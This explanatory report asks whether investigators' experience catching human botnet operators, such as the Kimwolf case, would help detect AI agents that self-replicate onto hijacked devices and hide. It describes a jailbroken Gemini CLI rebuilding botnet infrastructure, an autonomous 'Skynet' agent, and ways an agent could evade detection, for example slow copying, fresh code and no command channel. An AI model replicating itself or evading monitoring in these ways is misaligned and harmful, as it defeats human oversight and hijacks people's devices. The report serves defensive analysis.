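# Whether experience of catching human botnet operators would help to find AI agents that hide

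## What is being compared, and what would it mean for experience to transfer?

A botnet is a network of hijacked devices that a person or group, called its operator, controls without the owners' knowledge. Botnets have existed since the early days of the internet. Today they typically consist of cheap, poorly secured devices such as Android TV boxes, smart appliances and security cameras, according to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026). Operators use them to send spam, spread malicious software, and knock websites offline by having every device send traffic to the same target at once. Several hundred thousand devices can fill a target's connection so completely that ordinary visitors can't get through.

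Botnets are a large business. In March 2026 the US Justice Department, together with German and Canadian law enforcement, moved against four botnets that had together infected more than three million devices. DoNews' Chinese explainer *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026) recounts that the operators had launched hundreds of thousands of attacks, some with ransom demands, and had sold other criminals the use of the devices. The devices' owners kept paying for the electricity and the internet connection.

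Investigators have more than two decades of experience finding botnets and the people who run them. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet "with a persistent botnet", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet*. If AI agents ran such a botnet and tried to keep it hidden, would that experience help investigators find it?

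### How a botnet works, and what its operator does all day

An operator first needs a way into other people's devices. Mirai, the malicious program behind a 2016 botnet, searched the internet for devices and tried common factory-set usernames and passwords. Early versions carried only 64 combinations, enough to capture large numbers of cameras and routers. The attacker then installs a small program, the bot, which opens a command channel, the connection through which the hijacked device receives orders and reports back. In the simplest design every bot contacts one central server, but in a peer-to-peer design the bots pass orders to one another, so the police have no single server to seize.

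After that, the operator can direct every device with one command. Mirai's operators used the devices they controlled to attack Sony's PlayStation Network. The attack also hit Dyn, a company that helped to run the internet's address system, and cut off Amazon, Reddit and Twitter for many users in the United States and parts of Europe.

Running a botnet involves a lot of routine maintenance between attacks. Help Net Security's *Russian cybercriminal used jailbroken Gemini CLI to rebuild botnet infrastructure* (2026) shows this work in unusual detail, because the operator, a Russian speaker known as "bandcampro", had handed most of it to an AI agent, and researchers at the security company TrendAI studied a month of logs. The botnet consisted of eight computers in a dental clinic. In its final form, each machine contacted the server every five seconds, or more than 17,000 times a day, to fetch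 commands to run. When firewalls and antivirus software started to block the relay service that carried this traffic, the operation had to move to a new server. The agent, Google's Gemini CLI, which had been prompted to ignore its safety rules, did the first part of the move in six minutes. It then found that traffic was still divided between the old server and the new one, and told the operator to shut the old one down.

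Operators also have to hold on to the devices they have hijacked. *The rise of mega botnets weaponizing hacked devices for internet-scale attacks* (Jacobs, 2025) reports that after US authorities broke up one botnet in 2025, rivals rushed to take over up to 95,000 devices it left behind. One competitor, Aisuru, got more than a quarter of them.

### What it would mean for an AI agent to live there

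An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, so that it can plan and carry out many steps by itself. The model itself is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the file can run a copy. Software called the harness passes the model's output to the tools and returns the results to the model. Running a trained model to produce output, which is called inference, takes memory and processing power every time. This is the main physical difference from an ordinary bot, which needs very little of either because a person has already decided what it should do.

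Only some models could end up running on a stranger's television. Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that the largest models, some of which may have more than five trillion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights), have to run in data centres, where their developers can watch them and switch them off. But anyone can download an open-weight model, and no company controls where it runs. Some open-weight models have only a few billion parameters.

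Autonomous replication means that an AI agent sets up a working copy of a model on another machine without human help. In an Anthropic study, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) liken it to a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next without human input. The AI version either carries the model's weights with it or downloads them from a public site. The UK's AI Security Institute says that an agent in the wild would also need to be able to obtain the weights in the first place and find the money or computing power to keep running.

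An agent could use hijacked machines in more than one way, and anyone searching for it would want to know which. Its weights might be stored on the devices themselves. Zhou and Freeman split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 model across 15 TV boxes that cost about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for the model, but together they ran it at 0.39 tokens (roughly, word fragments) per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. At that speed, writing a 1,000-token plan takes about 43 minutes. GLM-5.2, the only open-weight model that completed Anthropic's simplified replication test unaided, has 744 billion parameters and would not fit on such hardware.

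Michael Bailey, a professor at Georgia Tech and co-author of a 2017 study of Mirai, expects something closer to existing botnets. In Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* he suggests that most devices would hold only a small coordinating program that takes instructions from elsewhere in the network. Or the agent might carry no weights and use stolen credentials to run on a commercial AI provider's service, as TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* also describes. The provider's records would then contain every request the agent made. So an "AI-run botnet" could mean home devices that store gigabytes of weights, ordinary-looking bots controlled by an AI agent, or a stolen account with an AI provider.

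The line between human-run and AI-run operations is also blurred. In the dental clinic case, Gemini did all the coding and 90% of the fault-finding, but a person chose what to attack. Another agent, which the security company Symantec calls Skynet, had more autonomy. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* reports that people wrote its instructions, but these let it take up to 100,000 steps without human approval while it looked for exposed AI systems to add to a botnet. This report considers an agent with still more independence, which runs copies of itself on hijacked machines and takes orders from nobody. No such network had been discovered as of late 2026, but a well-hidden one may not have been found.

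### Four things that can be hidden

Hiding a botnet can mean hiding any of four things. The first is the program on a device, which can be hidden from the device's owner and from antivirus software. The second is the traffic between devices, which can be hidden from the internet providers and network administrators who are in a position to see it. The third is the identity of whoever is in charge, and it is usually the police who want to know this. The fourth is the existence of the network as a whole. A thousand owners might each find and delete a strange program without anybody realising that the programs belonged together.

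Kimwolf, a botnet of more than 1.8 million Android devices, shows that a botnet can be well hidden on individual devices and still be conspicuous as a whole. It could reach that size only if very few owners noticed anything wrong. Yet in 2025 it briefly ranked above Google in a chart of top websites, according to Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*. Anyone who looked at the chart could tell that something enormous was out there, but not who was in charge of it.

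When Skynet attacked a decoy system that Symantec had set up, it revealed its entire set of instructions. The decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of internet addresses, but Symantec did not say how many attackers were behind them or how many real victims Skynet had compromised.

When an AI is in charge of a network, it is less clear what identifying the culprit means. There may be no name, no home address and nobody to arrest. Investigators would instead have to ask which model is running, who released it, and whether any person gave it the task. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report on detection for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, put a more basic question first, which is whether a given activity comes from an agent or a person. Investigators could find a network, map it and clean it up without learning the answer.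 That hardly matters if they only want the devices back, but it matters a lot if they are waiting for the culprit to make a human mistake.

### Transfer, and three reasons to doubt it

Transfer is the extent to which a method that found human-run networks would also find AI-run ones. It has to be judged separately for each method, because each relies on a particular trace and on someone in a position to see it. Signatures, for example, are known patterns in code or traffic that defenders use to recognise threats they have seen before. They transfer only if an agent reuses code or habits that defenders have already recorded. A method that follows payments works only if the network spends or earns money, whoever runs it.

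A method may also transfer only partly, so that it still finds agents but takes longer than it does with humans. The usual measure of this is dwell time, the number of days between a break-in and its discovery. Some kind of monitoring might, for example, expose human intruders after two weeks on average but an agent only after two months. In the extra six weeks, a network that doubled every few days could grow to hundreds of times its size.

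People who expect poor transfer credit an AI agent with three advantages over a human operator.

One possible difference is that an AI agent could plan its operational security, meaning the habits that keep someone from revealing who they are, what they do and that they are there. A human operator has to keep these habits up when tired, bored or short of money. An agent, on this view, could work them out in advance and then simply follow them.

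Another is adaptation in real time. Mittelsteadt and colleagues point out that conventional botnets behave the same way on every device, so a single patch or shared signature can stop all of them at once. An agent could decide afresh what to do on each machine. Bailey thinks this is less new than it sounds, because Mirai already ran on many kinds of device. AI might remove the need to rework the code by hand for each new type of chip, but he was not persuaded that Anthropic's experiments had shown even that "in a compelling way".

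The remaining advantage would be the ability to find zero-days, which are software flaws that attackers can use before the maker knows of them or has a fix. Zero-days in widely used software have been so expensive to develop that mostly states have had them, and Mirai broke into devices with a short list of passwords instead. An agent that found its own zero-days could enter even devices whose owners had secured them properly, and no signature would exist for the break-in because nobody would have seen one like it before.

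An agent can have some of these advantages without the others. It might be excellent at finding flaws but careless about the traffic it causes afterwards, or careful about secrecy but unable to get past a decent password.

### Who expects what

The dispute about whether a large AI-run botnet is possible is easy to confuse with the dispute about whether anyone would notice one. On the first, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, doubts in CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?* that agents could get the computing power they would need to take over the internet on a major scale. Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* (2026) reports that Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, detected "vendor exaggeration" in Anthropic's study. Someone can doubt that such a botnet is possible and still think it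 would go unnoticed if it did exist.

Some security practitioners are fairly relaxed about whether defenders would notice such agents. In one experiment, AI agents broke into deliberately vulnerable machines and set up working copies of a model there. Jamieson O'Reilly, an expert in offensive cybersecurity, expects the result to look much less frightening on a company network with "even a medium level of monitoring", according to Futurism, because sending 100 gigabytes across the network for each newly hacked machine is very conspicuous. Michał Woźniak, another practitioner, also expects ordinary monitoring to detect such agents.

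Jeffrey Ladish directs Palisade Research, the AI safety group that ran the experiment, and draws nearly the opposite lesson from it. Ladish thinks the world is quickly approaching a point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy its weights to thousands of computers. Mittelsteadt and colleagues think a "significant detection gap" between conventional attacks and attacks by agents is likely, because detection depends on repetition and agents may not repeat themselves enough. They say agents may leave signatures of their own, but expect these to be harder to establish and to go out of date sooner.

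The two camps are partly talking about different places. O'Reilly has in mind a company network that somebody monitors. Zhou and Freeman's experiment used the kind of TV box that people keep in their living rooms, where usually nobody monitors the network.

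## How were human botnet operators found, and what of those who were not?

Investigators have found very large botnets running on devices in people's living rooms. The best-documented recent case is Aisuru and its offshoot Kimwolf, which took over the same kind of cheap Android TV box that Zhou and Freeman used in their experiment. Security companies, a journalist and a US federal agent have all published accounts of how they tracked it. Finding the botnet and finding the person allegedly behind it were separate jobs that relied on different evidence.

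### How Aisuru and Kimwolf grew

Aisuru began infecting routers, cameras and similar devices in August 2024, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. By the middle of 2025 its operators were using it for record-breaking attacks. They then added a second program, Kimwolf, for Android TV boxes. Accounts of when Kimwolf started differ slightly. Synthient's *A Broken System Fueling Botnets* describes heavy activity from early August 2025, while KrebsOnSecurity (2026), the news site of the journalist Brian Krebs, reports that the operators used Aisuru to start spreading Kimwolf in October.

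Kimwolf reached devices that a home router normally shields from strangers on the internet. It did so through residential proxy networks, which rent out home internet connections so that a customer's traffic seems to come from an ordinary household. Many households own a device that belongs to such a network, perhaps a phone with a free game on it. Customers are supposed to be able to send traffic out through the home, but not to reach other devices in it. Benjamin Brundage, a 22-year-old student who had founded the security company Synthient, discovered that Kimwolf's operators had got round this restriction, as KrebsOnSecurity reported on 2 January 2026. The operators could then take over TV boxes on the home network that accepted commands from anyone without a password.

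Synthient found that 67% of the Android devices in the pool of IPIDEA, the largest residential proxy service, were open in this way, and that Kimwolf infected vulnerable devices within minutes of their joining the pool. By the end of December, Synthient put the botnet at more than two million devices. Brundage had also watched it recover from a takedown, growing back from almost nothing to two million devices in a couple of days.

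On 17 December Synthient warned 11 proxy providers about the weakness. IPIDEA had closed it by 28 December, and Synthient published the method on 2 January. This slowed Kimwolf down, but it also led other criminals to copy the method, and several new botnets were soon competing for the same devices.

### Decoy machines and malware samples

A decoy machine, or honeypot, is a computer that researchers put on the internet for attackers to find. It has no real users, so almost anyone who tries to get in is trying many other addresses too. On 12 November 2025 Synthient's decoys recorded a jump in requests from IPIDEA's network for one odd web address. On 1 December they captured the commands the attackers sent to new victims, which confirmed how Kimwolf was spreading and which servers supplied the malicious program. Synthient captured five more versions that month, as the operators kept changing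 their servers and files.

The decoys worked because the operators scanned for as many targets as they could. Their scanning often ran around the clock, and Synthient saw it stop only when somebody cut off the traffic or the operators rearranged their servers. An operator who picked targets one at a time might never have contacted a decoy.

The Chinese security company XLab started with a copy of the program, Kimwolf, which an unnamed partner gave it on 24 October 2025. The program contained the internet domain that the bots contacted for their orders. According to XLab's *Kimwolf Exposed*, this domain passed Google in the popularity chart a week later. Cloudflare, which publishes the chart, answers huge numbers of requests to translate domain names into network addresses. Millions of bots were looking this one up again and again, but it took a copy of the program to explain what the domain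 was for.

XLab checked VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products at once, and found that hardly any of them recognised Kimwolf. XLab thinks the operators wrote Kimwolf to avoid detection, replacing Aisuru's code because security products already had signatures for it.

The operators of Aisuru and Kimwolf didn't hide the connection between the two botnets very thoroughly. XLab found files from both with the same signing certificate, in the name of "John Dinglebert Dinglenut VIII VanSack Smith", and on 8 December it found a single server distributing both programs. Krebs wrote on 2 January that two different groups were probably responsible, but six days later his site, KrebsOnSecurity, reported XLab's evidence that it was one group. Unit 42 also thinks it was one group.

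### Redirected and seized command channels

Bots have to find their controller, so investigators who gain control of a domain that the bots look for can receive their reports instead of the operator. XLab gained control of one of the Kimwolf botnet's domains around 1 December. On 4 December, about 1.83 million different IP addresses contacted its server. The number was so high partly because somebody had disabled other Kimwolf domains that day, and the bots that could no longer reach those domains tried XLab's.

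The count could include the same TV box several times, because internet providers often give a home connection a new address. Synthient saw around 12 million addresses a week from a botnet that it estimated at roughly two million devices. The count also missed some devices, because XLab controlled only part of the command network and many TV boxes are off at any given time. XLab conservatively estimated the total at more than 1.8 million devices.

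By redirecting the bots, XLab learned how big the botnet was and that its devices were in 222 countries and regions, but not who ran it. The redirection also alerted the operators, who replaced their domains, and XLab's daily count fell to around 200,000. On 12 December the operators began to publish the location of their command server through a naming system on the Ethereum blockchain, where no company could remove it.

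Investigators learn more if they get hold of the command server. In December 2025 an employee of Lumen, a US internet and hosting company, noticed that known Kimwolf servers were communicating with a machine that Lumen hosted. The employee alerted Elliott Peterson, a special agent of the Defense Criminal Investigative Service who had earlier led the FBI's investigation of Mirai. According to Peterson's *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint* (2026), a search warrant then produced source code, records of thousands of attacks, and a log of the addresses from which administrators had connected. Much of the case against the suspect rests on those addresses, which were evidence about the people who ran the botnet and not just about the botnet itself.

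### Damage to victims

Victims can tell without a decoy that their website has gone down. Kimwolf's largest attacks reached around 30 terabits per second, which Peterson puts at roughly three times the previous record. One financial services platform calculated its losses at more than $4 million. Victims also confirmed that attacks had hit them at the dates and times in the server's records, which tied that server to the harm. The case came to a military investigative agency because some of the targets belonged to the US Defense Department.

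The operators could have drawn much less attention. XLab found that most of the time Kimwolf relayed traffic and carried out only a few attacks. Between 19 and 22 November, however, its operators issued 1.7 billion attack commands, spread over so many targets that few can have suffered much. XLab suspected that they were showing off. In January 2026 someone using a chat account that Peterson attributes to the suspect talked about removing the attack functions, because every attack spoiled the connections that the operators were renting out. An operator who cared only about money would have had a good reason to remove them.

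Quieter uses of a botnet still harm people, but the harm is harder to trace. When Synthient connected to a proxy service that Kimwolf had been installing on its bots, it saw a flood of attempts to log in to email servers and websites with stolen passwords. To a website's owner, these attempts appear to come from ordinary households. Other criminals take processing power. *Officials extradite Canadian man to US for alleged cryptomining spree* (Kapko, 2026) describes two men whom the authorities accuse of hijacking US universities' computers to mine cryptocurrency.

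Company networks were affected too. Infoblox's *Kimwolf Howls from Inside the Enterprise* reports that nearly a quarter of the company's cloud security customers had made lookups of Kimwolf domains. This suggests that their networks contained devices belonging to proxy services, though Kimwolf had not necessarily infected all of them. The finding doesn't refute O'Reilly, who was talking about transfers of 100 gigabytes, but it shows that suspicious traffic can pass through a monitored network unrecognized until somebody publishes the list of bad domains.

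Hiding can itself cause damage. In 2026, KrebsOnSecurity noted that users of I2P, an anonymous communication network, began to report disruptions when the Kimwolf botnet's operators started using it to protect their command servers.

Even a botnet that does a lot of obvious damage can last for years. According to the Justice Department's *Oregon man charged with administering “Rapper Bot” DDoS-for-hire Botnet*, Rapper Bot had been attacking victims in more than 80 countries since at least 2021. Prosecutors did not charge its alleged administrator until August 2025.

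### Identity, money and quarrels

The decoys, the copy of the program, the redirected domain and the attack traffic revealed the Kimwolf botnet, but they would have looked much the same whoever had been running it. The suspect's name came from records of accounts and connections, and from other people.

Peterson's argument starts with the administrators' log from the Lumen server. Some of the addresses in it belonged to services that conceal a user's real address. During the same months, somebody had used two of these addresses to log in to two accounts on the chat platform Discord, where the user discussed running a botnet and took credit for Kimwolf. The user had also sometimes logged in directly from a home connection in Ottawa. Canadian authorities established that on 24 to 26 September 2025 the internet provider had assigned one of those home addresses to Jacob Butler's residence, and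 that somebody had used it to log in to both accounts on each of those days. The Discord accounts also shared addresses with several Google accounts, one of them in Butler's own name.

None of these links would prove much alone. A concealment service may give the same address to many customers, and more than one person can use a home connection. Peterson argues that the links overlap too often, and at too many points, for several unrelated people to be responsible. The affidavit attributes the overlap to "significant operational security lapses". CyberScoop's *Alleged leader of Kimwolf, a sweeping botnet for cybercriminals, arrested in Canada* quotes Peterson as saying that Butler, "like many cybercriminals", did not always use the disguised addresses.

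Krebs had reached the same name by a different route. On 28 February 2026 KrebsOnSecurity traced the nickname "Dort", which Kimwolf's alleged administrator used, through public posts and stolen databases. An email address linked to Dort shared a password with only one other address, which someone had used in 2015 to register several Minecraft-related domains in Butler's name. If Krebs is right, some of the decisive mistakes were about ten years old, and being careful while running Kimwolf could not have undone them. An AI agent may not have a past comparable to a person's.

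Selling access also exposed the operators, because customers had to be able to find them. People connected with Kimwolf sold access through a Discord server with fewer than 150 members, which Krebs joined in late October 2025 and read without posting. On 24 November a member posted the address of a machine that was directing Kimwolf's proxy traffic, and XLab independently identified the same address two weeks later. Other proxy companies sent Synthient screenshots in which people behind Kimwolf offered cheap bandwidth for cash up front. Alaska Native News' *Canadian man arrested by international authorities, charged with administrating KimWolf DDoS botnet* reproduces the Justice Department's statement on the arrest, which lists transaction records among the evidence but gives no details.

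Rivals and alleged helpers also named people as operators. A Brazilian man who admitted to having helped market Aisuru early on told Krebs that rivals had since taken over the botnet, and that Dort and another person, "Snow", controlled it. A rival has obvious reasons to make such claims. Peterson interviewed someone who claimed to have conspired with Butler, and warned that worry about their own guilt might bias this witness. But the witness knew details that had never been public. Another alleged helper told the Canadian authorities that Butler operated the botnet.

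Within hours of the report on 2 January, somebody wiped the Discord server's messages, attacked Synthient's website and published Brundage's personal information. In February a false report of a robbery brought police to Brundage's home. Peterson attributes the false report to Butler because, hours earlier, someone using another of Butler's alleged accounts had posted about making such a call and tagged a user called "Ben". A more patient operator would have ignored the researchers and left no such messages.

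Butler denied it all when Krebs called him. He admitted writing a Minecraft cheat years earlier, but said he had more or less left the internet in 2021 and somebody must be impersonating him, perhaps with a copy of his voice. Canadian police later searched his home, and Peterson says the devices they took contained videos Butler had filmed of himself launching attacks. These are investigators' allegations, and Butler has been charged but not convicted.

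### Seizure, arrest and return

On 19 March 2026, the US, German and Canadian authorities moved against four botnets, including Aisuru and Kimwolf. US agents seized domains, servers and other infrastructure, while police in the other two countries went after suspects. The Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) lists some 20 companies and other organisations that helped, including Lumen, Synthient, XLab and PayPal. No single participant had all the evidence. Lumen could see traffic between servers, Synthient had its decoys, and only the police could compel an internet provider to match an address to a household.

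US prosecutors charged Butler on 10 April but kept the complaint sealed until Canadian police had arrested him, on 20 May according to KrebsOnSecurity. By then the botnet was nearly two years old, counting from Aisuru's first activity. Sources told Krebs that the other main suspect was a 15-year-old in Germany.

The arrest may not have ended Kimwolf. In February, Unit 42 had already found a new version with a backup channel through Tor, another anonymity network. After the March seizure, experts told Peterson that the botnet was running again through Tor and that its attacks still reached several terabits per second. Someone had evidently kept enough of the command system, or enough control over the devices, to restart it.

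### How long intruders stay hidden

Nobody keeps regular statistics on how long botnets survive in people's homes. The closest figures are for organisations. Every year Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, publishes dwell times (how long intruders were inside before somebody discovered them) from the break-ins its staff have investigated. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median of 14 days for investigations during 2025, up from 11 the year before.

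The time taken to discover a break-in varied widely around the overall median. Organisations that discovered the break-in themselves did so after a median of nine days, while those that learned of it from outside did so after a median of 25. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities. Break-ins with a hidden access program called BRICKSTORM lasted 393 days on average. BRICKSTORM runs on network equipment that can't run ordinary security software, so the intruders stay where defenders have the fewest ways to detect them.

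The median dwell time is short partly because some attackers reveal themselves. In 14% of all cases, and 44% of those involving ransomware, the attackers told the organisation that they had broken in, as extortionists must to get paid. The dwell time in those cases measures how long the attackers wanted to stay hidden, and that limit would not apply to a network that never announced itself.

Mandiant can also count only the break-ins that somebody eventually discovered. Imagine 100 break-ins, of which investigators find 60, half of them within 14 days, while the other 40 carry on unnoticed. The published median would be 14 days, but the median for all 100 would be the time it took to find the 50th, which is among the slowest of the 60. The more intruders escape discovery, the more the published median understates how long a typical intruder goes unnoticed.

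For the same reason, it's hard to know what a rise in the median means. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, writes that the increase from 11 to 14 days probably reflects attackers who are better at evading defences. The full report attributes it to the number of espionage and North Korean cases. Neither explanation rules out that investigators had become better at finding old break-ins, since finding more intruders after a year would also raise the median.

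Old break-ins are also difficult to date. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days. If an intruder has been there for 393 days, the records of how and when it got in are gone, and investigators have to rely on whatever older traces survive. Mandiant's figures also come from organisations that it investigated after targeted attacks, so they are a poor guide to a TV box whose owner has never looked at a log.

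### Networks that stayed hidden for years

Some human-run networks have lasted far longer than Kimwolf. Raptor Train, a network of hijacked routers, cameras and storage devices, dated from May 2020, but Lumen's research team, Black Lotus Labs, only began to investigate it in mid-2023, around when it peaked at more than 60,000 active devices. In September 2024, Black Lotus Labs published its findings and the FBI announced that it had taken over the network's infrastructure. By then, more than 200,000 devices in total had been part of the network. The US government attributed it to Chinese state-backed hackers working for a company in Beijing. Black Lotus Labs had not seen the network flood any websites, the kind of damage that exposed Kimwolf.

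Ebury, a malicious program that steals login details from Linux servers, has been in use since at least 2009. The security company ESET published its first detailed analysis of it in 2014. A US court sentenced one of the people involved to 46 months in prison in 2017, but the operation continued without him. In 2024 ESET reported that Ebury had compromised about 400,000 servers since 2009, and that more than 100,000 were still compromised in late 2023.

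Socks5Systemz stayed out of public view for even longer. Criminals had been selling this proxy program since 2013, but the security company Bitsight did not describe the botnet behind it until November 2023, when it counted about 10,000 infected devices. A later analysis put the daily average at around 250,000 for January 2024. Socks5Systemz often arrived as a component of better-known malware, and analysts who saw it had tended to treat it as part of that malware, without recognising that it formed a separate network.

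These cases show that a network can stay hidden for three, five or ten years. Ten years may not be the limit, because the cases include only networks that were eventually found.

The record of botnets has a selection effect, because it includes only those that investigators found and names the operators of only some of those. Peterson's remark about "many cybercriminals" draws on long experience, but nearly all the investigations that the affidavit lists, which include Mirai, several of its descendants and Rapper Bot, concern botnets that existed to attack other people's websites. The accused in the Rapper Bot and Kimwolf cases are in their early twenties. Investigators' files would look the same whether most operators are young, loud and careless or investigators mainly catch the ones who are.

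The existence of undiscovered operators doesn't mean that there are many of them, or that their networks are large. Some traces also don't depend on anybody making a mistake, and those would expose careful operators too. The selection effect does mean that we can't take the proportion of careless people among those caught as the proportion among all operators.

### Estimating how many nobody found

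Biologists face a similar problem when they want to know how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back and later catch a second batch. If a tenth of the second batch carries a mark, the first batch was probably about a tenth of all the fish. This method is called capture-recapture, and it works with lists of botnet operators too. Suppose that two teams of investigators have each drawn up a list without consulting the other. The estimate of the total is

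N = n1 × n2 / m

where n1 and n2 are the numbers of operators on the two lists and m is the number who appear on both. A large overlap suggests that the teams have found nearly everybody. A small one suggests that there are many more to find.

The formula assumes that every operator is equally easy to find. To see how much depends on this, take an invented population of 200 operators, of whom 100 are careless and 100 careful. Each team has a 50% chance of finding any careless operator and a 5% chance of finding any careful one. On average the lists will look like this:

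| | Operators | On list 1 | On list 2 | On both | Found at least once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careless | 100 | 50 | 50 | 25 | 75 |
| Careful | 100 | 5 | 5 | 0.25 | 9.75 |
| Total | 200 | 55 | 55 | 25.25 | 84.75 |

The estimated total is 55 × 55 / 25.25, or about 120 operators. The teams have found about 85 between them, so they will think they have missed about 35, when they have missed about 115. Almost nine in ten of the operators they have found are careless, compared with half of all operators.

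The second team found only 27.5% of all operators, but it found 46% of those on the first team's list, which makes its search look more thorough than it was. This happened because the operators both teams found were almost all careless.

The estimate is too low whenever some operators are harder to find than others and the same ones are hard for both teams. If p is the chance that a team finds a particular operator, the estimate is about the true number multiplied by (average of p)² / (average of p²). Here that ratio is 0.0756 / 0.1263, or about 0.6, so the estimate for 200 operators is about 120. Unless p is the same for every operator, the average of p² is larger than the square of the average of p, which makes the ratio less than 1.

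Estimating the number of careful operators separately would work in theory, since 5 × 5 / 0.25 is 100. In practice, the number of people on both lists must be a whole number. In more than three cases out of four it would be zero, and the formula would give no answer. And if there were another thousand operators whom neither team had any chance of finding, both lists would be unchanged and the estimate would still be 120.

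Real investigators don't work independently either. XLab got its first copy of Kimwolf from a partner, and Synthient referred its readers to XLab's analysis. When teams share tips, the same names end up on both lists, which lowers the estimate further. Specialisation raises the estimate. If one team studies only TV boxes and the other only company servers, they will rarely find the same operator, and the formula will give a very large hidden population that may not exist.

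A second list would correct the error if it covered careless and careful operators equally well. Suppose it contained 30% of each group. It would then hold 60 names, of which on average 16.5 would also be on the first list. The estimate would be 55 × 60 / 16.5 = 200, which is the true total, even though the first list would still cover the two groups unequally. Inspecting a random sample of household devices would come closer to equal coverage than waiting for attacks or for operators to make mistakes, though it would be more likely to find operators who control many devices. It would also work only if the inspectors could recognise a careful operator's program when they saw it.

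## What traces must a hidden network leave, whoever runs it?

Some of the evidence against the Kimwolf botnet's operators existed only because they were careless. They boasted on Discord and signed two different programs with the same joke name. But they had to send requests to strangers' devices to grow the botnet, and researchers' decoys recorded those requests. The more of the evidence the operators couldn't avoid leaving, the more of the investigators' experience should apply to AI agents.

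### Three kinds of signal

We can sort detection signals by their source. Human failings produced most of the evidence that investigators used to identify people, such as logins from home, an old password, boasting and quarrels. Purchases that a criminal's known income can't explain also belong in this category.

Operators also leave traces when they reuse tools. Good malicious code takes time to write, so they use it again, and defenders who have seen it once can recognise it. Mittelsteadt and colleagues give the example of Stuxnet, Duqu and Flame, three programs for sabotage and spying whose shared code exposed connections between campaigns that had looked independent.

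The remaining signals come from what a network has to do to exist. It has to spread to new machines, and its parts have to communicate to act together. It also needs hardware to do its computing, and somebody has to pay for whatever it can't steal.

Lessons about human mistakes seem the least likely to help find AI agents, since an agent has no home internet connection or old teenage accounts to give it away. It may make mistakes of its own, but investigators didn't learn about those by catching human operators.

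Experience of tracing botnets through reused tools should partly transfer to AI agents. An agent can escape old signatures by writing fresh code, but it is unlikely to rewrite everything. In Palisade Research's replication experiment, described in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), the agents installed the same published program, vLLM, to run the copied model. But innocent people use common tools too, so a new copy of vLLM shows only that somebody is running a language model.

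Knowledge of the traces that a hidden network must leave should carry over best from botnets to AI agents, because those traces don't depend on who runs the network. Some should be even easier to see in an AI-run network, since a model is far larger than a bot and needs far more processing power.

Communication is an exception, because a copy of an agent that carries its own weights can decide what to do without the orders an ordinary bot needs. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect that AI-powered malware could work inside a victim's network with little or no command channel. Researchers could take over one of Kimwolf's domains, but independent copies of an agent might have no domains to take over.

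### The size of what has to move

The largest model that copied itself in Palisade's tests has 122 billion parameters, and its weights take up about 119 GB. A connection that carries one gigabit per second, as in a data centre or a well-equipped office, needs at least about 16 minutes to send the weights. A home connection that uploads 20 megabits per second needs about 13 hours, but it can send a 1 MB bot in less than half a second.

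These figures depend heavily on the model. Air and colleagues found that a newer model with only 27 billion parameters replicated more often than the 122-billion-parameter one. Compression shrinks the file further by storing each parameter less precisely, which somewhat reduces the model's quality. The 119 GB file uses roughly eight bits per parameter, and many people run models at four.

| What moves | Size | At 1 Gbit/s | At 20 Mbit/s |
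| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2, 744 billion parameters | over 1,000 GB | over 2 hours | over 4 days |
| 122 billion parameters, as in Palisade's tests | 119 GB | 16 minutes | 13 hours |
| 27 billion parameters at 8 bits | 27 GB | 4 minutes | 3 hours |
| 27 billion parameters at 4 bits | 13.5 GB | 2 minutes | 1.5 hours |
| 9 billion parameters at 4 bits | 4.5 GB | 36 seconds | 30 minutes |
| An ordinary bot | 1 MB | 0.01 seconds | 0.4 seconds |

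Even the smallest model here is 4,500 times the size of the bot. Downloading a model may still not stand out, because households regularly download that much data. A big video game can exceed 100 GB, and a TV box can use 4.5 GB in an evening of films. Households much less often send 119 GB to each other, which a network that spreads directly from home to home has to do. In a minority of Palisade's successful runs, instead of sending the weights, the agent had the new machine download them from Hugging Face, a public site for open-weight models. The site's records could then show which addresses had downloaded them.

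An agent could also copy itself slowly, so that no single day's traffic stood out. TechRadar reports that Anthropic's researchers see a trade-off here between stealth and speed, which works in the defenders' favour. If every copy repeatedly makes one more copy, the number of copies grows from one to about 1,000 in ten doublings. At 13 hours each, that takes less than six days. If the agent limited itself to 5 GB a day, each doubling would take 24 days and the whole process eight months, during which somebody might discover one of the copies.

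### A model split over several devices

A language model passes each token through a long series of layers, one after another. In a split model, each device stores a few of the layers, does its part of the calculation and sends the intermediate result to the next device. This result is a list of numbers, and in a large model it might contain 8,192 of them, at two bytes each. If the network produces 10 tokens per second, the traffic between two neighbouring devices is

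8,192 × 2 × 10 × 86,400 ≈ 14 billion bytes a day

or about 14 GB. That is only 1.3 megabits per second, less than a video stream. But it continues for as long as the model is working, and it runs between households that have no obvious reason to exchange anything. A chain of 15 devices has 14 such links, so a single copy of the model would generate about 200 GB a day.

The agent also generates traffic when it reads, because every token of a web page or log file has to pass through all the layers. Reading 100,000 tokens would send another 1.6 GB over each link.

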